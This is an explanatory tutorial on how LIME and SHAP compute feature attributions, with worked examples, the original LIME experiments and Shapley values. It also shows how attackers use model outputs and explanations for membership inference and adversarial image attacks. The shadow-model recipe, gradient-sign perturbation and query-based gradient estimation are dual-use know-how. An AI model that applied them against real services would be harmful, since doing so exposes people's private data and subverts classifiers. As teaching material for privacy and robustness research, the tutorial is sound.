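# LIME and SHAP: what they compute, and their use in membership inference, adversarial example generation and adversarial detection

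## The two tools and the three tasks

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining single predictions of a machine learning model. Given an input and the model's output, each method gives every part of the input a numerical score for how far it pushed the output up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to help people decide whether to trust a prediction before acting on it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which bases its scores on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

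Security researchers have since used the same numbers for other purposes. Some try to infer from them whether a model's training data included a particular person's record. Others use them to choose which parts of an image to alter so that a classifier gets it wrong, or to detect inputs already altered in that way.

### Classifiers, queries and gradients

A classifier is a function that sorts an input into one of a fixed set of classes. It receives the input, such as a photograph, an email or a row of hospital data, as a list of numbers $x$ and returns one probability per class, adding up to 1. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, call this list of probabilities the prediction vector. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. A model that reads a patient's symptoms might return 0.85 for flu, 0.10 for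 a cold and 0.05 for an allergy. Below, $f(x)$ is the probability of one chosen class, here flu.

Training adjusts the model's parameters (in a neural network, often millions of weights) to make a loss small on the training records. The most common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This loss is about 0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

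Querying a model means sending it an input and reading its output. Anyone with an account at a prediction service can do this without knowing the model's parameters. Some services return the whole prediction vector, while others return only the predicted label.

Gradient access gives an outsider much more. The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which the probability changes when one number in the input changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. Computing the gradient exactly normally requires the parameters, because the software has to work backwards through the network from output to input, a process called backpropagation.

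The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and "black-box" for one who knows little or nothing beyond what queries return. Gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, object that researchers use "black-box" for very different situations, such as a service that returns only labels and one that hides its parameters but returns the full gradient with every answer. They therefore record what the attacker knows about the model separately from what the service returns. If the model is linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, its gradient is $w$, so a single answer from the service that returns gradients reveals every weight.

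### Feature attribution

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. LIME identifies sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can use this list to judge whether the prediction has a sensible basis.

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature moved a particular prediction. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, describe how these numbers are usually read. A high positive number means the feature had a strong effect on the label, a negative number means it favours other labels, and a number near zero normally means it was largely irrelevant.

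LIME and SHAP attributions are also additive, in a sense that Lundberg and Lee make exact. The explanation is a small linear model

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if component $i$ of the input is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_i$ is that component's score, and $\phi_0$ is the value with every component absent. With invented numbers for the flu patient: start at 0.10, add 0.45 for sneezing and 0.40 for headache, subtract 0.10 for the missing fatigue, and the total is the model's 0.85. SHAP values must add up to the model's output exactly, while a LIME explanation may miss it by some margin.

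A component is a unit that a person can recognise, and it may differ from the units the model uses in its computation. A text classifier may represent words as long numerical vectors, but LIME keeps or removes whole words. For images, the component is usually a superpixel, a contiguous patch of similar pixels, because the score of one pixel among thousands would mean little.

There are two broad ways to compute the scores. LIME and Kernel SHAP (the version of SHAP that works on any model) only query the model. They send it many masked samples, which are copies of the input with some components removed or replaced, and fit a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Gradient methods compute the model's sensitivity to each feature directly, without masked samples. In the simplest of these methods, the score of feature $i$ is $\partial f/\partial x_i$.

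These procedures measure different things, so they can give very different scores for the same feature even when both are correct about the model. Suppose the flu model's predicted probability climbs steeply around five sneezes per hour and is flat beyond ten, and the patient sneezes fifty times an hour. One sneeze more or less barely changes the prediction, so the gradient is close to zero. Removing the sneezing altogether makes the probability drop sharply, so a masking method gives it a large score.

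The kind of access a study assumes depends on which version of SHAP it uses. Kernel SHAP needs only queries, but Lundberg and Lee also describe Deep SHAP, which is faster because it passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network, and so requires access to the network itself. An attacker who can only query the target model therefore cannot run Deep SHAP on it.

### Membership inference

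*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that researchers train on cancer patients' records to predict from a patient's bodily measurements how they will react to a drug. An attacker has one person's measurements and can query the model. The predictions do not reveal whether this person has cancer, since the model returns a drug reaction for anyone's measurements. But because every training record came from a cancer patient, an attacker who can establish that this person's record was in the training data learns that they have cancer.

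Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. A record that was in it is called a member. The task concerns the extra risk a person runs by having their record in the training set, which is different from what a model reveals about people in general. Shokri and colleagues point out that a model that has learned a true correlation between a visible trait and a disease allows inferences about everyone with the trait, whether or not they contributed data, and that no useful model can avoid this.

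*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker receives the record and its true label, and may query the model and draw more data from the population. The attacker must then guess whether the record came from the training set, which random guessing gets right half the time.

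Better guesses are possible mainly because of overfitting, which means that a model performs better on its training records than on new records from the same population. For example, Shokri and colleagues used the Texas hospital data, which recurs in this research. The data covered 67,330 inpatient stays, each with 6,170 yes-or-no features, and they trained a model on 10,000 of them to predict which of the 100 most frequent procedures a patient had undergone. The model was right on 66% of its training records and 51% of the others.

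That gap alone is enough for a crude attack, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues use as a baseline: guess "member" whenever the model gets the record right. With equally many members and non-members, the attack is correct on the members that the model classifies correctly and on the non-members that it gets wrong, so its accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} + (1 - \text{acc}_{\text{test}})}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

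For the hospital model, that comes to 57.5%. A more sophisticated attack has to beat this figure to show that it has found a subtler signal. One candidate is the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on members because training lowers their loss. Another is the input's distance from the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. Training tends to push that boundary away from the training points, so a member can often be changed more before its label flips.

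Overfitting is a common cause of leakage, but not the only one. Shokri and colleagues found that a model's type and structure also matter, so a model may leak less than a less overfitted one with a different type or structure.

An attacker who wants to learn the telltale pattern needs examples with known answers, and the target's owner will not supply them. Shokri and colleagues solved this with shadow models, which the attacker trains as stand-ins for the target:

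1. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training data. This can be a separate sample from the same population, records made up from its statistics, or synthetic records found by searching for inputs that the target classifies with high confidence.
2. On parts of this data the attacker trains several shadow models, preferably with the same algorithm or the same commercial service as the target.
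3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records, labelling the outputs "in", and with records held back from training, labelling those outputs "out".
4. From these labelled outputs the attacker trains a further classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" from "out".
5. The attacker queries the real target with the record in question and gives the output to the attack model.

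The recipe allows outputs other than a prediction vector. If the service also returns an attribution, the attacker can append it to the vector at steps 3 and 5.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. For example, a classifier might label an altered image of a stop sign "speed limit", even though a person would still see a stop sign. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

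The phrase "slightly altered" needs a numerical limit, because otherwise an attacker could replace the whole picture. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three common measures of the change. $L_0$ counts how many input values changed, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. These measures can rank the same alterations in opposite order. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 1/255, a single step in 8-bit image storage, gives an $L_0$ of 3,072, an $L_2$ of about 0.22 and an $L_\infty$ of about 0.004. Changing one number from 0 to 1 gives 1 on all three measures. None of them matches human perception perfectly, and attacks under different limits are not directly comparable.

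*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can matter, using only a linear score $w \cdot x$. Suppose an attacker can change each of the $n$ input values by at most $\epsilon$. Moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score increases it by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. The limit $\epsilon$ stays the same as images get larger, but the effect grows with $n$. With $\epsilon = 1/255$ and $m = 0.01$, the score of the 3,072-number image rises by 0.12, which in a logistic model would lift a probability of 5% to less than 6%. The score of a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 numbers, rises by 5.9, which would lift the same 5% to 95%.

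An attacker with gradients can apply this idea to a neural network too. The sign of the gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss increases, and Goodfellow and colleagues move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction at once:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the change to the image, $J$ the loss, $\theta$ the parameters and $y$ the correct class. One backward pass through the network is enough.

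An attacker who can only query the model can't read its gradient directly. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel value up and then down and comparing the outputs. Doing this one value at a time for all 3,072 values takes 6,144 queries per estimate. If the service returns only labels, the attacker can start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move along the decision boundary towards the original. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it using its own gradients, and hope that the result also fools the target. According to NIST, the main difficulty in this setting is keeping the number of queries low. A hint about which pixels matter would therefore be useful.

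In adversarial detection, the defender uses a detector that examines each input, or the model's behaviour on it, and raises an alarm if the input looks manipulated. Detection is harder when the attacker knows how the detector works, because the attacker can then search for inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

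### Counting hits and false alarms

Membership attacks and detectors both end in a score per case, with a threshold above which the case counts as flagged. Take an attack that has scored ten records. The five members received 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and the five non-members 0.85, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold:

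| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% |

Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC is also the fraction of member/non-member pairs in which the member has the higher score. Five members and five non-members make 25 pairs, and the member has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUC is 18/25, or 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a detector, the positives are the adversarial inputs and the negatives are the clean ones.

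Carlini and colleagues argue that AUC is the wrong measure for privacy because it averages over all thresholds, including those that nobody would use. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first fully exposes anyone. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%.

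Counting false alarms matters more when members are rare, and Rezaei and Liu (2020) observe in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that in reality most candidate records are non-members. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 records, of which 1,000 are members. At a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the attack flags 900 members and 9,900 non-members, so about one in twelve flagged records is a member. At a TPR of only 10% but an FPR of 0.1%, it flags 100 members and 99 non-members, so about half of the flagged records are members.

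### What an attribution could add

LIME and SHAP could plausibly help with all three tasks. If members of the training set tend to lie farther from the decision boundary than non-members, the model's output should respond differently when parts of a member are changed. An attribution summarises such responses, so it may differ between members and non-members. An attacker building an adversarial image can use the attribution to rank the regions on which the prediction depends, then concentrate a limited number of changes or queries where they have the most effect. A manipulated image may get its wrong label through an odd set of pixels, in which case its attribution could look unusual compared with those of ordinary images of the same class, even though the image itself looks normal.

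An attack that uses an attribution may succeed for other reasons. To measure what the explanation adds, Oksuz and colleagues propose comparing the attacker with the same attacker without the explanation, keeping the prediction output, background knowledge and number of queries fixed. The gain from adding the explanation is the marginal leakage. They note that many studies do not isolate it because the attack with explanations also uses a new query strategy, optimiser or architecture. The same comparison makes sense for adversarial images and for detectors, where a simpler ranking of pixels or the model's confidence might have worked as well as the attribution.

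## Computing a LIME explanation

LIME's linear formula only has to approximate the model near one input, meaning on that input and masked samples of it. Ribeiro and colleagues call this local fidelity. A word that determines how the model classifies one email may have no effect on how it classifies another, so LIME fits a new formula for each input it explains.

### The objective

A mask $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which components of the input $x$ are present, and $z$ is the masked sample that results. LIME looks for the linear formula $g(z')$, with one score $\phi_i$ per component and an intercept $\phi_0$, that minimises

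$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

- $f(z)$ is the model's probability for the class in question, given the masked sample. For a model with several classes, LIME explains each class separately.
- $g(z')$ is the formula's guess at that probability, so the squared bracket is the error on one sample.
- $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ is the sample's weight. $D$ measures how far the sample is from the original input, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
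- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if at most $K$ components have a non-zero score and to infinity otherwise, which makes $K$ a hard limit.

LIME limits the formula to $K$ non-zero scores because a formula with a thousand might imitate the model well, but nobody could understand it.

### The algorithm

1. The user divides the input into components, such as the distinct words of a text or the superpixels of an image.
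2. LIME draws $N$ random masks and builds the masked samples. In the 2016 version it first draws how many components to keep and then which ones, so lightly and heavily masked samples are equally common.
3. LIME sends every masked sample to the model and records the probability that comes back.
4. LIME computes each sample's weight from its distance to the original.
5. LIME selects $K$ components with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many scores to exactly zero.
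6. LIME fits the scores of those $K$ components by weighted least squares and reports them.

Step 5 uses lasso as a shortcut, because finding the best 10 of 100 superpixels by trying every set would mean fitting about 17 trillion regressions. Lasso adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute scores. LIME starts with a penalty high enough to make every score zero, then lowers it until $K$ components have entered the formula. The penalty also shrinks the scores of the selected components, so step 6 refits them without it. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that this procedure gives no guarantee about the set it selects.

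Unlike the paper, the LIME package makes Lasso optional, according to its documentation. By default, the package adds components one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. For more than six, it fits all the components together and keeps those with the largest scores. It then uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large scores. Two studies that report using LIME may therefore have selected components by different rules.

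### What the user has to choose

The package needs several decisions before it can explain anything, and its defaults for text and images differ:

| Choice | Default for text | Default for images |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A distinct word, with all its occurrences together | A superpixel from the quickshift algorithm, which groups nearby pixels of similar colour |
| Removal | Delete the word | Fill the patch with its own mean colour |
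| Drawing a mask | Draw how many words to remove, then which | Toss a fair coin for each superpixel |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Components shown | 10 | 5 |

For text, LIME by default treats all occurrences of a word as one component. Removing "good" from a review deletes every "good" in it, and the word gets a single score. If the model uses word order, the user can make each occurrence a separate component. The package then replaces each removed word with a placeholder so that the other words keep their positions.

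For images, the fill colour can decide whether LIME notices a patch at all. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out what LIME converges to when the model is a weighted sum of pixel values. The score of a patch is then

$$\phi_j = \sum_{u \in \text{patch } j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u),$$

where $\lambda_u$ is the model's weight on pixel $u$, $x_u$ is the pixel's value and $\bar{x}_u$ is the value that replaces it. If a patch has one uniform colour, filling it with its mean colour changes nothing, and its score is zero however heavily the model relies on it.

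The same thing can happen with real classifiers. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight fill colours on a photograph that a network had classified as "band-aid", including black, the mean colour of the whole image and the colour of the neighbouring patches. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important patch with any of the eight. It did when they used a second neural network to paint plausible background over the removed patches and a little beyond their edges. The model may also still recognise a removed object if its patch leaves a distinctive outline.

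LIME can't explain some model behaviour, whichever patches and fill are used. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of individual patches can't explain the label.

The width $\sigma$, which defaults to 0.25, is harder to choose. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, know of no principled way to set it. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2.

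The default distance for text and images is the cosine distance between the mask and a list of all ones, which equals $D = 1 - \sqrt{q}$, where $q$ is the share of components kept. The software divides by $2\sigma^2$ instead of the $\sigma^2$ in the 2016 formula. At the default width, a sample that has lost a tenth of its components gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02.

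For images, LIME draws hardly any samples close to the original, even though its weights favor them. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the coin tosses that decide which superpixels to keep. For one photograph of a bird with 84 superpixels, tossing a fair coin for each means that nearly all of the 1,000 samples keep between 28 and 56 of them, and the weights over that range run only from 0.24 to 0.76. The resulting scores mostly describe how the model responds to images with about half of their content missing. If the model's output is nearly the same for all such images, the regression has almost no variation to fit. The paper proposes drawing the same number of samples at every level of masking and then adjusting the weights to compensate.

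### A worked example

Take an invented model that estimates the probability that a picture shows a bicycle. The picture has three patches: A contains the wheels, B the frame and C some sky. Writing $a$, $b$ and $c$ for 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it is not, the model computes

$$f = 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.40ab.$$

Wheels add 0.20 and a frame adds 0.10. When both are present, the model adds another 0.40, because wheels attached to a frame are much better evidence of a bicycle than either part alone. C does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect the output.

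Three patches allow only eight masks, so LIME can use each of them once and no randomness enters. Let each removed patch halve a sample's weight. This is the 2016 kernel with $D$ equal to the square root of the number of removed patches and $\sigma$ of about 1.20. There is no limit on the number of components. The last two columns show the fitted formula's output and the model's output minus it:

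| Patches present | Weight | Model | LIME's formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.80 | 0.756 | +0.044 |
| A, B | 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.756 | +0.044 |
| A, C | 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.389 | −0.089 |
| B, C | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.289 | −0.089 |
| A | 1/4 | 0.30 | 0.389 | −0.089 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.289 | −0.089 |
| C | 1/4 | 0.10 | −0.078 | +0.178 |
| None | 1/8 | 0.10 | −0.078 | +0.178 |

With these weights the regression has a simple solution. The score of a patch is the weighted average of the model's outputs with the patch present, minus the weighted average with it absent. For A, the four masks that include it have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 and outputs of 0.80, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.30, which average 0.633. The four masks without A average 0.167. The difference, 0.467, is A's score. The same calculation for B gives 0.600 − 0.233 = 0.367, and for C the two averages are equal, so its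 score is 0. The intercept has to make the formula's weighted average over all eight masks match the model's, which is 0.478, and this requires −0.078. The explanation is

$$g = -0.078 + 0.467a + 0.367b + 0c.$$

LIME ranks the patches correctly and gives the sky a weight of zero. But for the whole picture, the formula gives 0.756, while the model outputs 0.80.

### Why the total misses the prediction

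The gap of 0.044 comes entirely from the term $0.40ab$. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the ridge penalty, LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each. The constant and the terms $0.20a$ and $0.10b$ are already linear, so the fit reproduces them exactly. The product $ab$ is 1 if both patches are present and 0 otherwise, and no linear formula can behave like that. The closest one under these weights is

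$$ab \approx -\tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{2}{3}a + \tfrac{2}{3}b.$$

With both patches present, this gives 8/9 instead of 1. The shortfall of 1/9, multiplied by 0.40, is the 0.044. With one patch it gives 2/9 instead of 0, and with neither it gives −4/9, which pushes the intercept below zero. The intercept is therefore a poor estimate of the model's output for an empty picture, which is 0.10. A large error there adds little to the fitting loss because heavily masked samples have little weight.

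*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses "completeness" to mean that the scores add up to the prediction minus the output for a baseline input. If the baseline here is the empty picture, the scores should add up to 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, but LIME's add up to 0.833. LIME's objective doesn't require completeness, whereas SHAP values for the same model must add up to exactly 0.70.

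A different width would change both the gap and the scores:

| Effect of removing one patch on the weight | A | B | Total for the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all samples count equally) | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Weight halves | 0.467 | 0.367 | 0.756 |
| Weight falls to a tenth | 0.564 | 0.464 | 0.797 |

A narrower kernel brings the total closer to the model's 0.80. The scores move towards 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, which is how much the output drops when only that patch is missing from the full picture. With equal weights, each score is instead the patch's average effect over all combinations of the other patches. Each row is a correct fit under its own weighting, so a LIME score is hard to interpret without knowing the kernel width.

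Limiting the number of components makes the total worse. With $K = 1$, LIME would report only A, still at 0.467, and the intercept would rise to 0.167 because it would include B's average effect. The total would be 0.633.

The problem grows with the number of patches that a model needs together. Garreau and Mardaoui study a detector that outputs 1 if a particular shape is fully visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans $p$ patches, each of them gets a score of about $1/2^{p-1}$ when the kernel is wide. For a shape that spans five patches, each score is about 0.06. Removing any one of these patches changes the output from 1 to 0, but a reader could easily conclude from the low scores that none of them matters much.

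To help the user notice a bad fit, the package returns the formula's value for the original input, here 0.756, and a weighted $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the formula accounts for. In the bicycle example, $R^2$ is 0.91. An attack that uses only the scores discards both values.

### Choosing which explanations to show

One explanation covers one prediction, and a person deciding whether to trust a whole model has time to look at only a few. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, chooses them. It first explains many inputs and puts the absolute scores in a table $W$ with a row for each input and a column for each component, such as a word. The importance of word $j$ is

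$$I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i W_{ij}},$$

so a word that influences many predictions counts for more. SP-LIME then looks for a set of $B$ inputs whose explanations together contain words with the highest total importance, counting each word only once. A second review whose explanation relies on the same words as the first adds nothing.

Finding the best set of inputs exactly is infeasible for large collections, so SP-LIME adds one input at a time, always the one that adds the most importance not yet covered. The resulting set is guaranteed to cover at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total. The method needs components that recur across inputs, as words do. A superpixel belongs to a single image, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the image version to future work.

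### The experiments of 2016

Checking an explanation requires knowing which features the model used. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of classifier that people can read directly, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and limited each classifier to at most 10 words per review. LIME then named 10 words per review, using 15,000 masked samples. On average it recovered more than 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both classifiers and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removes the most influential word, then the next, did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word from a tree's input often doesn't change its output.

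This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words in a simple model. However, recall doesn't fall when LIME also lists irrelevant words, as it must whenever a classifier used fewer than 10, and recall doesn't measure whether LIME's scores are the right size. The result also may not hold for neural networks, for which no such list of truly used features exists.

Two further tests used simulated users. In the first, the researchers declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and the simulated user had to spot predictions that would change without them. LIME beat all three alternatives, but two of them, the greedy and random methods, produce no scores, so their simulated user had to follow a cruder rule and reject any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. The second test paired random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on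 validation data but by at least 5 on test data, because some had relied on planted words that were informative only in the training and validation data. Over 800 runs, simulated users identified the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with the greedy method's, and choosing the examples with SP-LIME improved the results further.

The newsgroup experiment used a classifier that was flawed by accident. This support vector machine sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94.0% of held-out messages. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. To test the classifier outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. It was right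 on 57.3% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. They then removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second version. It was more accurate on the web pages, at 69.0%, but someone comparing the two on held-out newsgroup messages would have rejected it, because its accuracy there was only 88.6%.

They then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to choose between the two versions. Each person saw six-word explanations of six messages, and 100 people took part in each condition. Most chose the better classifier, and they did best with LIME explanations selected by SP-LIME. But people shown the greedy method's explanations also did well, so part of the benefit came from seeing influential words, regardless of the method used to find them.

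In a follow-up, workers who were not machine learning experts marked words for deletion from the worse classifier. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each of the first ten workers, leaving out the words that worker had marked. After two more rounds with new workers, there were 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although no worker had seen those pages. A round took each worker 3.6 minutes on average.

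For the last experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad model on purpose. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, choosing them so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course, ten of its predictions. Eight were correct. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

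| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is the stronger result because it shows that the students identified the specific fault. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because no group studied the photographs again without explanations or judged a sound model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether explanations make people better at judging models or just more suspicious of them.

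### Computing time and queries

In 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took about 10 minutes. More recently, Lindl and colleagues found that LIME took an average of 4.4 seconds per image for InceptionV3, a later version of the network, on an NVIDIA L40 graphics card with the package's default settings.

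By default, LIME queries the model 1,000 times to explain an image and 5,000 times to explain a text. Faster hardware does not reduce the number of queries, which matters more to an outsider who has to send each one to someone else's service.

Someone with access to the model's gradients can sometimes skip most of this computation. Garreau and Mardaoui averaged the gradient at 20 points on a straight line between the image and its fully masked version, multiplied it by the change in each pixel, and summed the products within each superpixel. They compared the five highest-scoring superpixels with LIME's top five, measuring overlap as the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images and 0.35 for InceptionV3 on photographs, where random choice would give about 0.05. The method fails for random forests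 because their output changes in steps and the gradient between steps is zero.

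## Computing SHAP values

LIME's scores depend on the kernel width, and their total can differ from the prediction. SHAP avoids both problems by using Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

### The Shapley value

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An obvious way to credit an employee is to measure how much the profit rises when she joins the people already there. But that depends on who they are, since a salesperson adds nothing on a day when nobody has made anything to sell. Shapley's solution is to average the rise over every order in which the employees could arrive:

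$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

- $N$ is the set of all $M$ players. When SHAP explains a prediction, the players are the components of the input.
- $S$ is a group of players that does not include $i$. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- $v(S)$ is the payoff that the group $S$ achieves without the others. Game theorists call the function $v$ a game. For a picture, $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the patches in $S$ are present.
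- The square bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the amount by which the payoff changes when $i$ joins $S$.
- The fraction is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. They can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders, and the players after $i$ in $(M-|S|-1)!$.

In the bicycle model, patch A (the wheels) can join four different groups:

| Already present | Share of orders | Output without A | Output with A | Contribution of A |
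|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | 1/6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.40, which is the wheels' score. The wheels raise the output by 0.20 if they are added before the frame and by 0.60 if they are added after it, and each case occurs in half of the orders. The frame (B) raises the output by 0.10 or 0.50, also in half of the orders each, so its score is 0.30. The sky (C) never changes the output, so its score is 0. The base value, which is the output when every patch is absent, is 0.10. The base value and the scores add up to 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.80.

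The rule also gives a more useful answer for the detector that needs all five patches of a shape. LIME gave each patch only about 0.06. In any order, the output changes only when the last of the five patches arrives. Each patch is last in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 0.20.

Shapley values do not show whether components work together. The bicycle model adds 0.40 when wheels and frame are both present, and the rule splits this equally between them. A model that computed $0.10 + 0.40a + 0.30b$ would get the same scores. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) therefore defines SHAP interaction values, which separate the joint effect of each pair from the individual effects. For the bicycle picture, they are 0.20 for the wheels, 0.10 for the frame and 0.40 for the pair, which match the terms in the model's formula.

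### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

There are many ways to divide 0.70 among three patches. Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley's method by listing three properties that an additive explanation should have.

**Local accuracy** means that the base value and the scores of the components present in the input add up to the model's output for that input. LIME violates this for the bicycle picture, where its total is 0.756 but the model outputs 0.80.

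**Missingness** means that a component already absent from the input gets a score of zero. Local accuracy can't guarantee this, because the additive formula multiplies an absent component's score by zero, so any score would leave the total unchanged.

**Consistency** concerns two models, $f$ and $f'$. If adding component $i$ raises the output of $f'$ by at least as much as it raises the output of $f$, whichever other components are present, then the score of $i$ must be at least as high for $f'$ as for $f$.

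Lundberg and colleagues show how a reasonable-looking method can fail the consistency test. The Saabas method, named after the developer who described it in 2014, explains a decision tree by following the input from the root to a leaf. At each split it records how far the average output changes, and it credits the change to the feature that the split uses. Take two trees that score a patient's risk. Model 1 outputs 80 if the patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Model 2 is the same except that a cough always adds 10. Model 1 splits on fever first and Model 2 on cough. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, a patient with both gets these scores:

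| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 20 | 25 |
| Output for this patient | 80 | 90 |
| Saabas scores for fever and cough | 20 and 40 | 40 and 25 |
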